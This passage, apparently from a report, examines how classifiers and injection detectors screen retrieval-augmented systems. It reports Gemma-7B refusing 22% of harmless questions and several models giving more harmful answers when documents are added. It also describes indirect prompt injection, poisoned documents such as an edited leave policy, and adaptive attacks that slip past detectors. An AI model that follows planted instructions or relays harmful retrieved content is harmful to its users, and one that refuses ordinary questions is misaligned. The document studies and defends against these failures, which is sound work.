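She and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first set the GPT-oss models to reason at length before giving a label. In about a fifth of cases, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a label, so they report results only for GPT-oss-120B. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Most of its input flips were still negative, though a smaller share than before, and it still missed more harmful questions with documents than without them. They judge that the method takes too much extra computation for routine use.

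*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) gives a possible reason for the small effect, although its experiments did not involve retrieved documents. In guardrail models with 1.24 and 3 billion parameters, written reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy. The reasoning reversed the model's first verdict on only about 5% of inputs and otherwise justified it, while using about 100 times as much compute. GPT-oss-120B is far larger, so the finding may not fully apply to it.

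The other remedy was a new prompt that warned the classifier that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and told it: "Ignore any retrieved passages. Do not classify them." The prompt lowered the flip rate of three of the five input classifiers and all five output classifiers, but by limited amounts. It also raised the share of flips that were negative in four of the five input classifiers.

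A lower flip rate can therefore come with more misses. Suppose a new prompt cuts a classifier's flip rate from 10% to 8% but raises the negative share from 72% to 85%. By the formula above, the added misses rise from 4.4 to 5.6 points. An operator who tracked only the flip rate would record this as an improvement.

### Ignoring the documents or inspecting them

The second remedy raises a larger problem. It is meant to make the classifier behave as if the documents were absent, and the flip rate rewards the classifier for doing so. The usual arrangement, in which the classifier never receives the documents, would therefore get the ideal score despite its coverage gap.

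She and colleagues chose this measure to test whether a general-purpose classifier judges the same request consistently. They study benign documents and leave out poisoned corpora, so it is reasonable for them to require an unchanged label. But an operator who adds documents to the classifier's input usually hopes to catch bad documents as well, which is possible only if the label can change.

| Question | Documents | Right label for the question | Right label for the documents |
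|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Benign | Safe | Safe |
| Harmful | Benign | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harmless | Hostile | Safe | Unsafe |

In the last row, the employee asks about leave, and one of the five chunks contains a planted instruction. A classifier that judges only her question should answer "safe" with or without that chunk. One that judges the whole prompt should change its label from safe to unsafe, but the flip rate penalizes that change. A single label cannot be right for both purposes. The experiment included no hostile documents, so a classifier could score well in it and still let every hostile chunk through.

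The revised prompt could therefore mislead an operator who copies it. A reviewer would see in the logs that the classifier received the full prompt, including the documents, and might conclude that the system screens them, even though the classifier is instructed to skip them. An operator needs to check both whether text reached the classifier and whether the classifier was supposed to judge it.

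Dropping the instruction and asking for a label on the whole prompt doesn't solve the problem either. The closest tests to this case are Chen and colleagues', in which the harmful text could appear anywhere in a longer benign text. At 1,024 words, Llama Guard 4 detected a quarter of the harmful texts and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detected about four-fifths. These texts were requests and answers from benchmarks, not planted documents, and most of the classifiers were built to recognise harmful subjects rather than injected instructions. On this evidence, a content classifier that reads the whole prompt will often miss one bad chunk among several good ones, though how often depends heavily on the classifier.

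An operator can avoid the conflict by requesting two labels, one for the user's message without the documents and one for the documents. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that classifying parts of the input separately helps. Their best repair split long inputs into segments and treated the whole input as unsafe if the classifier flagged any segment, which raised average scores by about 22 points in six guardrails.

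### Classifiers designed for longer or mixed inputs

Some developers are trying to train classifiers that use the documents properly. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built an injection detector of about 0.5 billion parameters that reads the question and the retrieved text together. Rai starts from the opposite premise to She and colleagues, that a good detector has to change its label for a sentence depending on the setting, because the same sentence can be harmless in one and hostile in another. For example, an order to delete earlier output belongs in a disk-utility manual but is suspicious in a retrieved news article.

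On 659 test cases, the new detector caught 99.4% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 2.6% of safe items. A public detector from Protect AI, which reads only the retrieved text, caught 88.8% with 7.0% false alarms. Rai also tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence was legitimate in one document and hostile in another. The new detector labelled both cases correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's.

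The question contributed less to this result than one would expect from the detector's design. Without the question, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks and false alarms rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%, but it caught none without the documents. Rai ran this comparison on the full test set and not on the pairs, where the question should matter most, so it is unclear how much of the detector's lead on the pairs comes from reading the question and how much from training on similar examples.

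The high scores also come from narrow tests. One language model generated both the training and the test data, another checked the labels, and nobody tested the detector against an attacker who adapts to it. Rai also tried 300 passages from an outside benchmark, each containing fabricated facts but no instructions. The detector flagged two of them (0.7%), while the same model had caught 14.3% before training. Reading the question and documents together did not help the detector catch this kind of poisoning, which its training had left out.

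*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) addresses the length problem by analysing how the parts of a text relate to one another. It reports better detection of harmful content in long inputs and fewer false alarms across several guardrails.

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for the consistency that She and colleagues found missing. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms: a user's prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of an agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained the model to represent different forms of the same case similarly when they had the same label. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, their 0.6-billion-parameter classifier scored 45 points higher on average than the model they started from, and lost only 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses.

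None of the five forms includes retrieved documents. A developer could add a form that attaches them to the question and keeps the original label when they are benign. But the training data would also need cases in which a hostile document changes the correct label for the whole prompt. Without such cases, the model could learn to give consistent labels by ignoring the documents.

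## How well can retrieved documents be screened on their own?

If an operator runs a classifier on the retrieved chunks without the user's message, each label applies only to a document, which removes the conflict between judging the question and judging the documents. The operator still has to choose what the classifier looks for. Public tests show that the same injection detector can catch nearly all the planted instructions in one collection and almost none in another.

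### From document to decision

Software first cuts the text to a length the classifier can read. The fifteen injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a study by Zhuowen Liu, read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Most of them cut off anything longer, leaving the rest of the text unscreened. For Prompt Guard, which needs long texts split into segments, Liu kept the highest score from any segment. A 1,000-character chunk is roughly 250 tokens and fits in one segment, but whole emails and reports often don't.

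The classifier then labels each chunk, and the operator's software acts on the label. It can drop a flagged chunk and answer from the rest, keep the chunk but record a flag for somebody to review, or refuse the whole question. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one of the five chunks retrieved for the employee's question about leave. Dropping it does little harm unless that chunk held the carry-over limit. Recording a flag doesn't change her answer, but it would not have stopped a hostile chunk either. Refusing gives the most protection but also blocks the most harmless questions, because one wrong label among five is enough to trigger a refusal.

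If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign chunks and its errors are independent, the share of questions with at least one false alarm grows from 4.9% with five benign chunks per question to 18.2% with twenty. An operator who drops flagged chunks loses 1% of the benign ones in both cases, but one who refuses flagged questions turns away nearly one in five harmless questions with twenty chunks. Reducing that to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.05% per chunk.

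Liu's data allow a rough check on the assumption that errors are independent. A detector called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign tool outputs, in tasks that averaged 3.5 outputs each. If its errors were independent, about 70% of tasks would have a false alarm, and the actual share was 60%. For a second detector, ProtectAI v2, the formula gives 71%, and the actual share was 69%. The formula somewhat overstates the problem, but not by enough to make a detector with a high error rate usable.

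### Screening at indexing and at query time

An operator can screen a document when it enters the corpus or each time the retriever returns a chunk of it. A deterministic detector will give an unchanged chunk the same label both times, so the two options differ mainly in timing and the amount of computation they need.

For a stable corpus, screening at indexing usually requires fewer checks than screening at query time. A collection of 100,000 chunks needs 100,000 checks at indexing, while a million questions that retrieve five chunks each need five million at query time. Nobody waits for an answer during indexing, so an employee can review flagged documents before they go live. At a 1% false positive rate, the screen would hold back about 1,000 benign chunks, and if nobody reviews them, they will be missing from every answer. The labels also go out of date, so the operator has to scan again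 when a document changes or a better detector becomes available.

Screening at query time covers the text the model is about to read, including web pages and tool results that never passed through the index. It is also the only stage at which a detector can consider the user's question, though so far this has not helped much. Rai's detector performed almost as well without the question. When Liu added the user's request to the input of Sheltron, a small detector built for agents, the false alarm rate on one set of benign tool outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers do not document that use, so Sheltron may not have been trained to handle it.

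An injection detector does not defend against every poisoned document at either time. Xu and colleagues note that detection can reduce harm once retrieved text reaches the model, but that preventing corpus poisoning also requires checks on where documents come from and who may add them.

### What each kind of detector misses by design

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared an injection detector and a content classifier on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each tool flagged.

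| | Harmful requests | Indirect injections | Harmless texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 (injection detector) | 36.7% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (content classifier) | 97.4% | 27.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but missed nearly three-quarters of the indirect injections, many of which ask for something that would be innocent if the user had asked for it. Prompt Guard 2 missed most of both. Running both classifiers and acting on either flag would have caught between 37% and 65% of the indirect injections, depending on how many of the same ones they caught. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and the paper promotes a different kind of detector. The harmful requests were also mostly short prompts rather than documents, so the 97.4% is weak evidence that Llama Guard would catch a dangerous passage in a manual.

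False claims are even harder to detect. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) placed disinformation among the documents for a set of factual questions and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer. It did so 81% of the time without a defence, 81% with PIGuard screening the documents, and 74% with Meta's Prompt Guard. On the same question set, PIGuard cut the success rate of directly planted instructions from 49% to 21%, but the false documents contained no instructions for it to detect. Another detector, Attention Tracker, reduced the success rate of false claims to 1%, but also reduced correct answers on clean documents to zero.

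A content classifier would also miss false claims about harmless subjects. Its false alarms are likely to involve toxicology references, criminal case files and malware reports, because these discuss what its developers trained it to recognise.

Injection detectors also raise false alarms on legitimate specialist text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still flagged about a third of harmless security-related texts from public collections. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) No threshold on any of the three detectors they trained kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of those texts. Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test items written in the same style, but most false alarms on the public texts remained. A simple word-counting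 detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts. Shire and Kim chose their inputs to provoke false alarms and used single English prompts instead of retrieved chunks, so an ordinary corpus should produce lower rates.

### Azure Prompt Shields

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a commercial service that analyses documents separately from the user's prompt. A developer can send a prompt, a list of documents, or both. mozilla.ai, which publishes software for calling such services, explains in *Azure Prompt Shields* that the service analyses only the parts the developer supplies. A developer who leaves out the documents will still get a valid result, but only for the prompt. The service returns one yes-or-no result for the prompt and one for each document, so the developer can drop a flagged document and keep the others. Because it returns no score, the developer cannot adjust a threshold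 to reach a chosen false positive rate.

Microsoft lists ten classes of document attack. Six consist of commands meant to falsify or promote information, open access to systems, gather or delete data, make the model unusable, commit fraud or spread malware. The other four are general ways of getting round a model's rules, which the service also looks for in user prompts. An incorrect leave allowance, stated as a plain fact, belongs to none of the ten. The published classes also give no reason to expect the service to recognise a wrong dose, although one of Microsoft's own scenarios describes a healthcare provider using it to check uploaded medical documents for "harmful or misleading content".

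In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, the developer also chooses where to scan for document attacks and what happens when one is detected. The scan can run at two intervention points, user input and tool response. An assistant that retrieves documents by calling a tool needs the scan at tool response. In "block" mode, the service filters out what it detects. In "annotate" mode, it reports the detection but still passes the text to the model, so the developer's code has to act on the report.

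Microsoft suggests responding to false alarms by switching from blocking to annotating, reviewing which attack classes cause them, and considering exemptions for trusted sources. Annotating leaves any real injection in the prompt unless other code removes it. Exempting a source is safe only if outsiders cannot write to it, which rules out most inboxes and shared drives. An optional feature, spotlighting, marks documents as less trustworthy for the answering model, but it does not replace detection.

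Neither of Microsoft's two pages gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for documents. Microsoft warns that the service may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and names eight languages in which it has trained and tested the service. mozilla.ai says it has no benchmark results for the service, and Liu's comparison left out commercial products. These sources therefore give buyers no public figure to compare with the open detectors.

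### What tests on documents and tool results have measured

Liu's study, posted in October 2026, is the broadest independent comparison of open detectors. Two of its datasets, AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline), simulate tasks for AI agents and include the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which are benign by construction. He then planted known attacks in the data, reran the calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. The third dataset, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with and without planted instructions, and is the closest of the three to what a document assistant retrieves.

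The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns give false alarms at the default threshold on ordinary text (project descriptions, business emails and educational web pages) and on AgentDojo's tool outputs. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold is set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary text | False alarms: tool outputs | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
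|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of direct jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, but it caught only 10.4% of the injections in BIPIA's documents. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks but caught little more than a third of the BIPIA injections. An operator who used only the agent results to choose a detector for a document assistant could choose Wolf Defender, which caught one in thirty of the BIPIA injections.

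Training on similar text seems to explain PIGuard's 95.1%. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks used in the main test, but they came from the same generator and used the same kinds of document. Training on the attack instructions alone did not help. Liu planted 62 attack instructions in τ-bench outputs, and PIGuard had trained on 53 of them as short prompts. It caught 52% of the outputs containing those 53 and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine. Detectors seem to do better when they have trained on text that looks like the text they will screen, but Liu could audit only two detectors' training data this way, so the explanation is less secure for the rest.

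Some of the instructions planted in BIPIA are for unrelated, harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught 20% or less.

Formatting also affects false alarms. When Liu stripped the markup from project descriptions, PIGuard's false alarms on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. An operator who does this should also give the model the stripped version, or the model will receive text that the detector did not screen. But removing field names from AgentDojo's outputs did not fix detection, as PIGuard still caught only 3% of injections at the 1% setting.

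These are one researcher's results. Liu discloses that he used Claude, an AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, and he has published the code for others to check. He set each threshold on the same benign items he used for testing, which favours the detectors.

General-purpose language models can do the screening instead. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the agent tasks, but only 15% and 8% in BIPIA. The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fomin tested four versions of such a prompt and found that they detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The version that reached 93% also flagged 91% of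 BIPIA's benign emails.

Geng and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded after screening, which also depends on the model that reads the text. They planted phishing links, advertisements and fake error messages in 13 datasets. When they inserted the attacker's task unchanged, it succeeded 56% of the time on average without a defence, 30% with Prompt Guard and 27% with PIGuard. The results differed sharply by document length. On short encyclopaedia passages, PIGuard cut the success rate from 86% to 15%. On long government reports, it cut the rate only from 85% to 80%, and Prompt Guard made no difference. The longer text may have diluted the attack, or the input may have been truncated. Either would be a reason to screen chunks separately instead of whole documents. Screening also made answers less accurate on clean text. On one set of web passages, Prompt Guard reduced the share of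 correct answers from 97% to 51%.

Developers can report far better figures than other researchers find. *PromptArmor* (2025) presents a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected text. Its developers report a false positive rate of 0.56% and a false negative rate of 0.13% with GPT-4.1. Geng and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 42% to 6% on AgentDojo, but only from 56% to 50% on their own documents. The choice of underlying model may account for part of the gap, since the developers' false negative rate was 15.74% with the older GPT-3.5.

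Results also differ between kinds of data within a single benchmark. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection detector protecting a GPT-4o agent reduced the attack success rate from 34.3% to 15.5% overall. The rate fell from 36.6% to 6.5% in banking tasks, but only from 13.9% to 11.0% in office tasks.

Tests that use attacks fixed in advance overstate how well defences work against attackers who can adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest attack's average success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model once attackers could revise their attempts.

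AI developers sometimes publish attack success rates for whole models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks with an adaptive attacker. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others. These figures describe what the model did after reading hostile text, so they are not a detection rate for a document screen. But because success rates can rise so much with repeated attempts, an operator should ask how many attempts any percentage is based on.

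### When hostile chunks are rare

Suppose one chunk in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile chunks with a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million chunks:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 (0.9%) are correct. This low rate matters most to an operator who has people review the flags. At a minute per flag, reviewers would spend 168 hours to find 90 hostile chunks, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If the software drops flagged chunks automatically, the operator loses 1% of the benign material, however rare attacks are.

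The rate of injections may be lower still on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, if each page counts as one chunk, about one in 1,400 of the flags from the detector above would be correct. The true rate is probably higher, because a phrase search misses injections that are worded differently. The rate could also be far higher in a company's inbox if somebody is targeting the company. More than half of the pages that matched a phrase were harmless, and tutorials and news articles about prompt injection were common among them. A security team's own document collection would be full of such pages.

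If one chunk in 10,000 is hostile, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 benign chunks, for half the flags to be correct. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any detector achieves that. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had the best result in the study, flagging none of 1,872 benign tool outputs, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is no higher than 0.009%, an operator would need to run it on about 33,000 benign chunks without a false alarm.

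## Can the model's refusals and the output classifier catch what was missed?

If harmful text gets past the earlier checks, the answering model may still refuse, or an output classifier may block the answer. Refusals help mainly when the user asks for something harmful. When an outsider has edited the leave policy, the model has no reason to refuse the employee's harmless question. Several studies have found that models refuse even harmful questions less often when given documents to answer from, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

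### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) first reported the problem in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine public datasets. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. In a comparison, it agreed with another automated judge 85% of the time.

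Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from seven of the study's 16 risk categories to all 16.

The researchers then checked whether the harmful content came from the documents. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe if any passage contained a harmful answer to the question, which they determined with two language models and a manual review. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models, and its last column shows how many of the unsafe answers produced with retrieval were based on safe sets.

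| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | Unsafe answers that came from safe documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 71.2% |

Safe document sets accounted for 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers because they were 18 times as common as unsafe sets. An unsafe set still made an unsafe answer four times as likely. Out of 10,000 questions, about 9,470 would come with safe sets and 530 with unsafe ones. At the rates in the table, the safe sets would lead to about 750 unsafe answers and the unsafe sets to about 170. If a perfect document screen had replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, the model's rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2%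 to about 7.9%.

In a sample of these cases, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, such as drawing on a passage about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the model's refusals don't carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the direct questions used in safety training, but they did not test this.

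A low rate of unsafe answers can also come from incompetence. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. No other model refused more than 5%.

All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens in current systems.

### What changes when the documents contain the answer

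To separate the effect of harmful information from that of a harmful subject, Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled exactly which documents the model received. They used a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles that contained potentially harmful details. Their experiments, published in September 2026, used a balanced set of 346 questions in 20 categories of harm, with no more than 20 questions in any category. Five open models answered each question under four conditions:

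- **No documents.** The model used its own knowledge.
- **Oracle.** The model received the one article that contained the answer. An automated check rated 200 of these articles as answering the question fully and 146 as answering it partly.
- **On-topic.** The model received two or three articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer.
- **Random.** The model received articles on unrelated, safe subjects, usually three.

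Another language model compared each answer with the expected harmful answer and marked it accurate if the answer conveyed at least one of the specific facts or a workable version of the method. Two people checked 100 of these verdicts. One agreed with 95% of them and the other with 96%. The table shows the share of answers marked accurate.

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
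| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Even the two most cautious models, Llama and Phi, gave the harmful information about four times in ten when the article contained it.

The very low figures for random documents are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer only from the documents. Many refused because the documents did not cover the subject. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about a violent act because the act was harmful, but with random documents it refused because the articles were about gardening. The second kind of refusal is likely to disappear once the retriever finds a relevant article. An operator who tests a model on a corpus without dangerous documents and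 counts every refusal as a sign of safety will overestimate the model's safety.

Models that were better at using documents tended to give fewer harmful answers. Phi-4 was the most accurate model on harmless questions with the answer supplied (91.9%) and the least accurate on harmful ones. Across the five models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.70. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more capable model must be less safe.

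### Why accuracy is not the same as harm

An accurate answer can be harmless, such as one that names a historical event any reader could look up, and a harmful answer can be inaccurate by the benchmark's standard. With on-topic articles, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, but the safety judges flagged clearly more of its answers than without documents. In one case, Qwen wrote that the articles lacked the requested details, then gave a general list of steps that didn't match the expected answer but still helped with a harmful task.

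Judged harm is therefore a fairer measure than accuracy for comparing these results with the earlier study by An and colleagues. Both studies found that retrieval can make a model less safe without any attacker, and that models that are safe without documents tend to be among the safest with them. Qwen is an exception to the second finding, because it was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with oracle or on-topic articles. Its behaviour fits the earlier study's finding that a related document can draw out harmful knowledge the model already has.

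The studies disagree on how general that effect is, since most models in the newer one showed little or none of it. Differences in the questions may explain part of this. The earlier study included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which a model can do with almost any related material. The newer benchmark left out such requests and asked for particular facts, which a model cannot give if neither it nor the documents contain them.

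The results with random documents are also weaker evidence about long prompts than they seem, because the random documents may have been much shorter than the on-topic ones. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's example record, the on-topic articles total about 33,900 characters and the random ones about 8,300. If that is typical, a much longer set of random documents would be a better test.

The study ran each model once, used only English Wikipedia, and tested no commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

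### The effect depends on the model

A third study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), helps settle the disagreement. It tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, with and without real web pages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with a page on an unrelated subject, and 2.25 with a page that argued against the harmful act or warned about it. The subject of the page therefore mattered more than the presence of extra text.

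Warning pages raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points. They lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 0.05 and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.17, which was not a statistically reliable change. The benchmark by Indira Saravanan and Fraser also tested these three models, using different questions, documents and judges. There, too, on-topic articles made Qwen clearly less safe and had no such effect on Gemma or Llama. An operator cannot infer a model's behaviour from an average over other models and has to test the one in use.

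Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models, leaving out requests about copyright, which the warning pages mostly didn't match. The score rose in all six, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the three studies tested a current frontier model.

The open models' average score across all pages was also higher when they fetched the page with a tool in response to the harmful request (2.66) than when they fetched it in an earlier, harmless turn (2.44). The researchers think a model that has already started to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. An assistant that searches by calling a tool normally fetches pages in response to the request. However, the effect was small, and it went the other way in DeepSeek-V3, one of the closed models.

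### How far output classifiers agree

The benchmark by Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard as its three safety judges. Operators can use these classifiers as output filters, so their classifications of 6,920 answers are also evidence about output filtering.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

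κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66 with each other. ShieldGemma's kappas with those two were lower, at 0.47 and 0.48.

Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of all answers and WildGuard flagged 19.6%, so chance alone would make them agree on about 72%. A kappa of 0.66 implies that they actually agreed on about 90%, mostly on answers that both passed. About 12% of the answers were flagged by both and another 10% or so by only one, so both classifiers flagged only slightly more than half of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

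The differences are larger within categories. The table shows the share of answers that each classifier flagged, averaged over the five models and four conditions.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
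| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma's rate for fraud is near zero, probably because none of the four policies the researchers ran it with names fraud. Those policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. An operator who relied on ShieldGemma alone would have almost no protection against answers that help with scams, even if the classifier applied its own policies perfectly.

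These flag rates don't measure how often the classifiers were wrong, because many of the answers were refusals or harmless, and nobody established which ones a filter should have blocked. A classifier that flags 33% of answers about chemical weapons may be catching more harmful answers than one that flags 16%, or it may be raising more false alarms.

The accuracy scores give a minimum estimate of how many harmful answers the classifiers missed. Averaged over all models and conditions, 24.3% of answers were accurate, meaning that they conveyed the harmful information the question asked for. At least two of the three classifiers flagged 17.4% of all answers. Even if every flagged answer was accurate, more than a quarter of the accurate answers were not flagged by a majority. For Llama Guard 3 alone, the minimum is about 42%.

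Some of those answers may have been harmless in practice, since a single named fact was enough to count as accurate. But when the researchers read a selection, they found two large groups. One was mainly descriptions of historical events and non-violent crimes, which they thought the judges probably should have flagged in context. The other explained techniques in detail after saying the material was for educational purposes. In a system like this, an output classifier is most likely to miss harm when the answer reads like an encyclopaedia, as answers based on reference documents often do.

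### An output filter tested with retrieval

Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 as an output filter. They gave it the harmful request and the model's answer, and counted every flagged answer as a refusal. They treated an answer as harmful if GPT-4o scored it 3 or more. The share caught is calculated from their figures.

| How the page reached the model | Harmful answers before filter | Harmful answers after filter | Share caught | False positive rate |
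|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 85% | 7–9% |
| Text in the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 87% | 14–18% |
| Fetched in response to the request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 89% | 21–25% |
| Fetched in an earlier turn | 38.1% | 4.3% | 89% | 15–19% |

The output classifier caught most of the harmful answers. It caught a slightly larger share with retrieval than without, but more still got through because the models produced so many more of them. The false positive rate roughly tripled when the model fetched a page in response to the request, perhaps because even a harmless answer based on a page about a dangerous subject resembles a harmful one. Every request in the test was harmful, so ordinary requests, such as an employee's question about leave, would trigger far fewer false positives.

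The catch rate of nearly 90% seems inconsistent with the misses in the benchmark. The wording of the requests may explain much of the gap. In another experiment, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests on their own. When the researchers put a retrieved page where the answer would normally go, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs. The rate fell to 35.0% for the same pages when they replaced each request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page. The classifier flagged 45.6% of the pages on their own, so adding the neutral instruction made it less likely to flag them.

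The verdict therefore depended more on the request than on the text after it. An output filter should do well when the user states a harmful aim, but an input classifier could often catch those requests too. The filter should do worse when the request looks innocent and the harm comes from the document. The experiment used whole web pages in place of generated answers, so it did not measure how often a filter would catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

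### Why a groundedness check is not a safety check

Many retrieval systems also run a groundedness check on the answer, which assumes the retrieved documents are correct. AWS's "contextual grounding check" flags an answer that departs from the retrieved source or fails to address the user's question. AWS lists this check separately from its filters for harmful content because the two do different jobs.

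Suppose the genuine policy lets employees carry over 5 days of leave, and an outsider changes the figure to 15.

| Policy the retriever finds | Answer to the employee | Result of an ideal groundedness check | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (5 days) | 5 days | Passes | Yes |
| Genuine (5 days) | 15 days | Flagged | No |
| Edited (15 days) | 15 days | Passes | No |
| Edited (15 days) | 5 days | Flagged | Yes |

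If a retrieved document is false, even an ideal check of whether the document supports the answer will pass the wrong answer and flag the right one. The check will also pass a correct answer to a dangerous question if the model took it from a Wikipedia article, because the article supports the answer.

Some systems use a weaker test, such as the similarity score in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*. The answers "5 days" and "15 days" would probably get almost the same score, so such a check might miss an error even when the policy is genuine.

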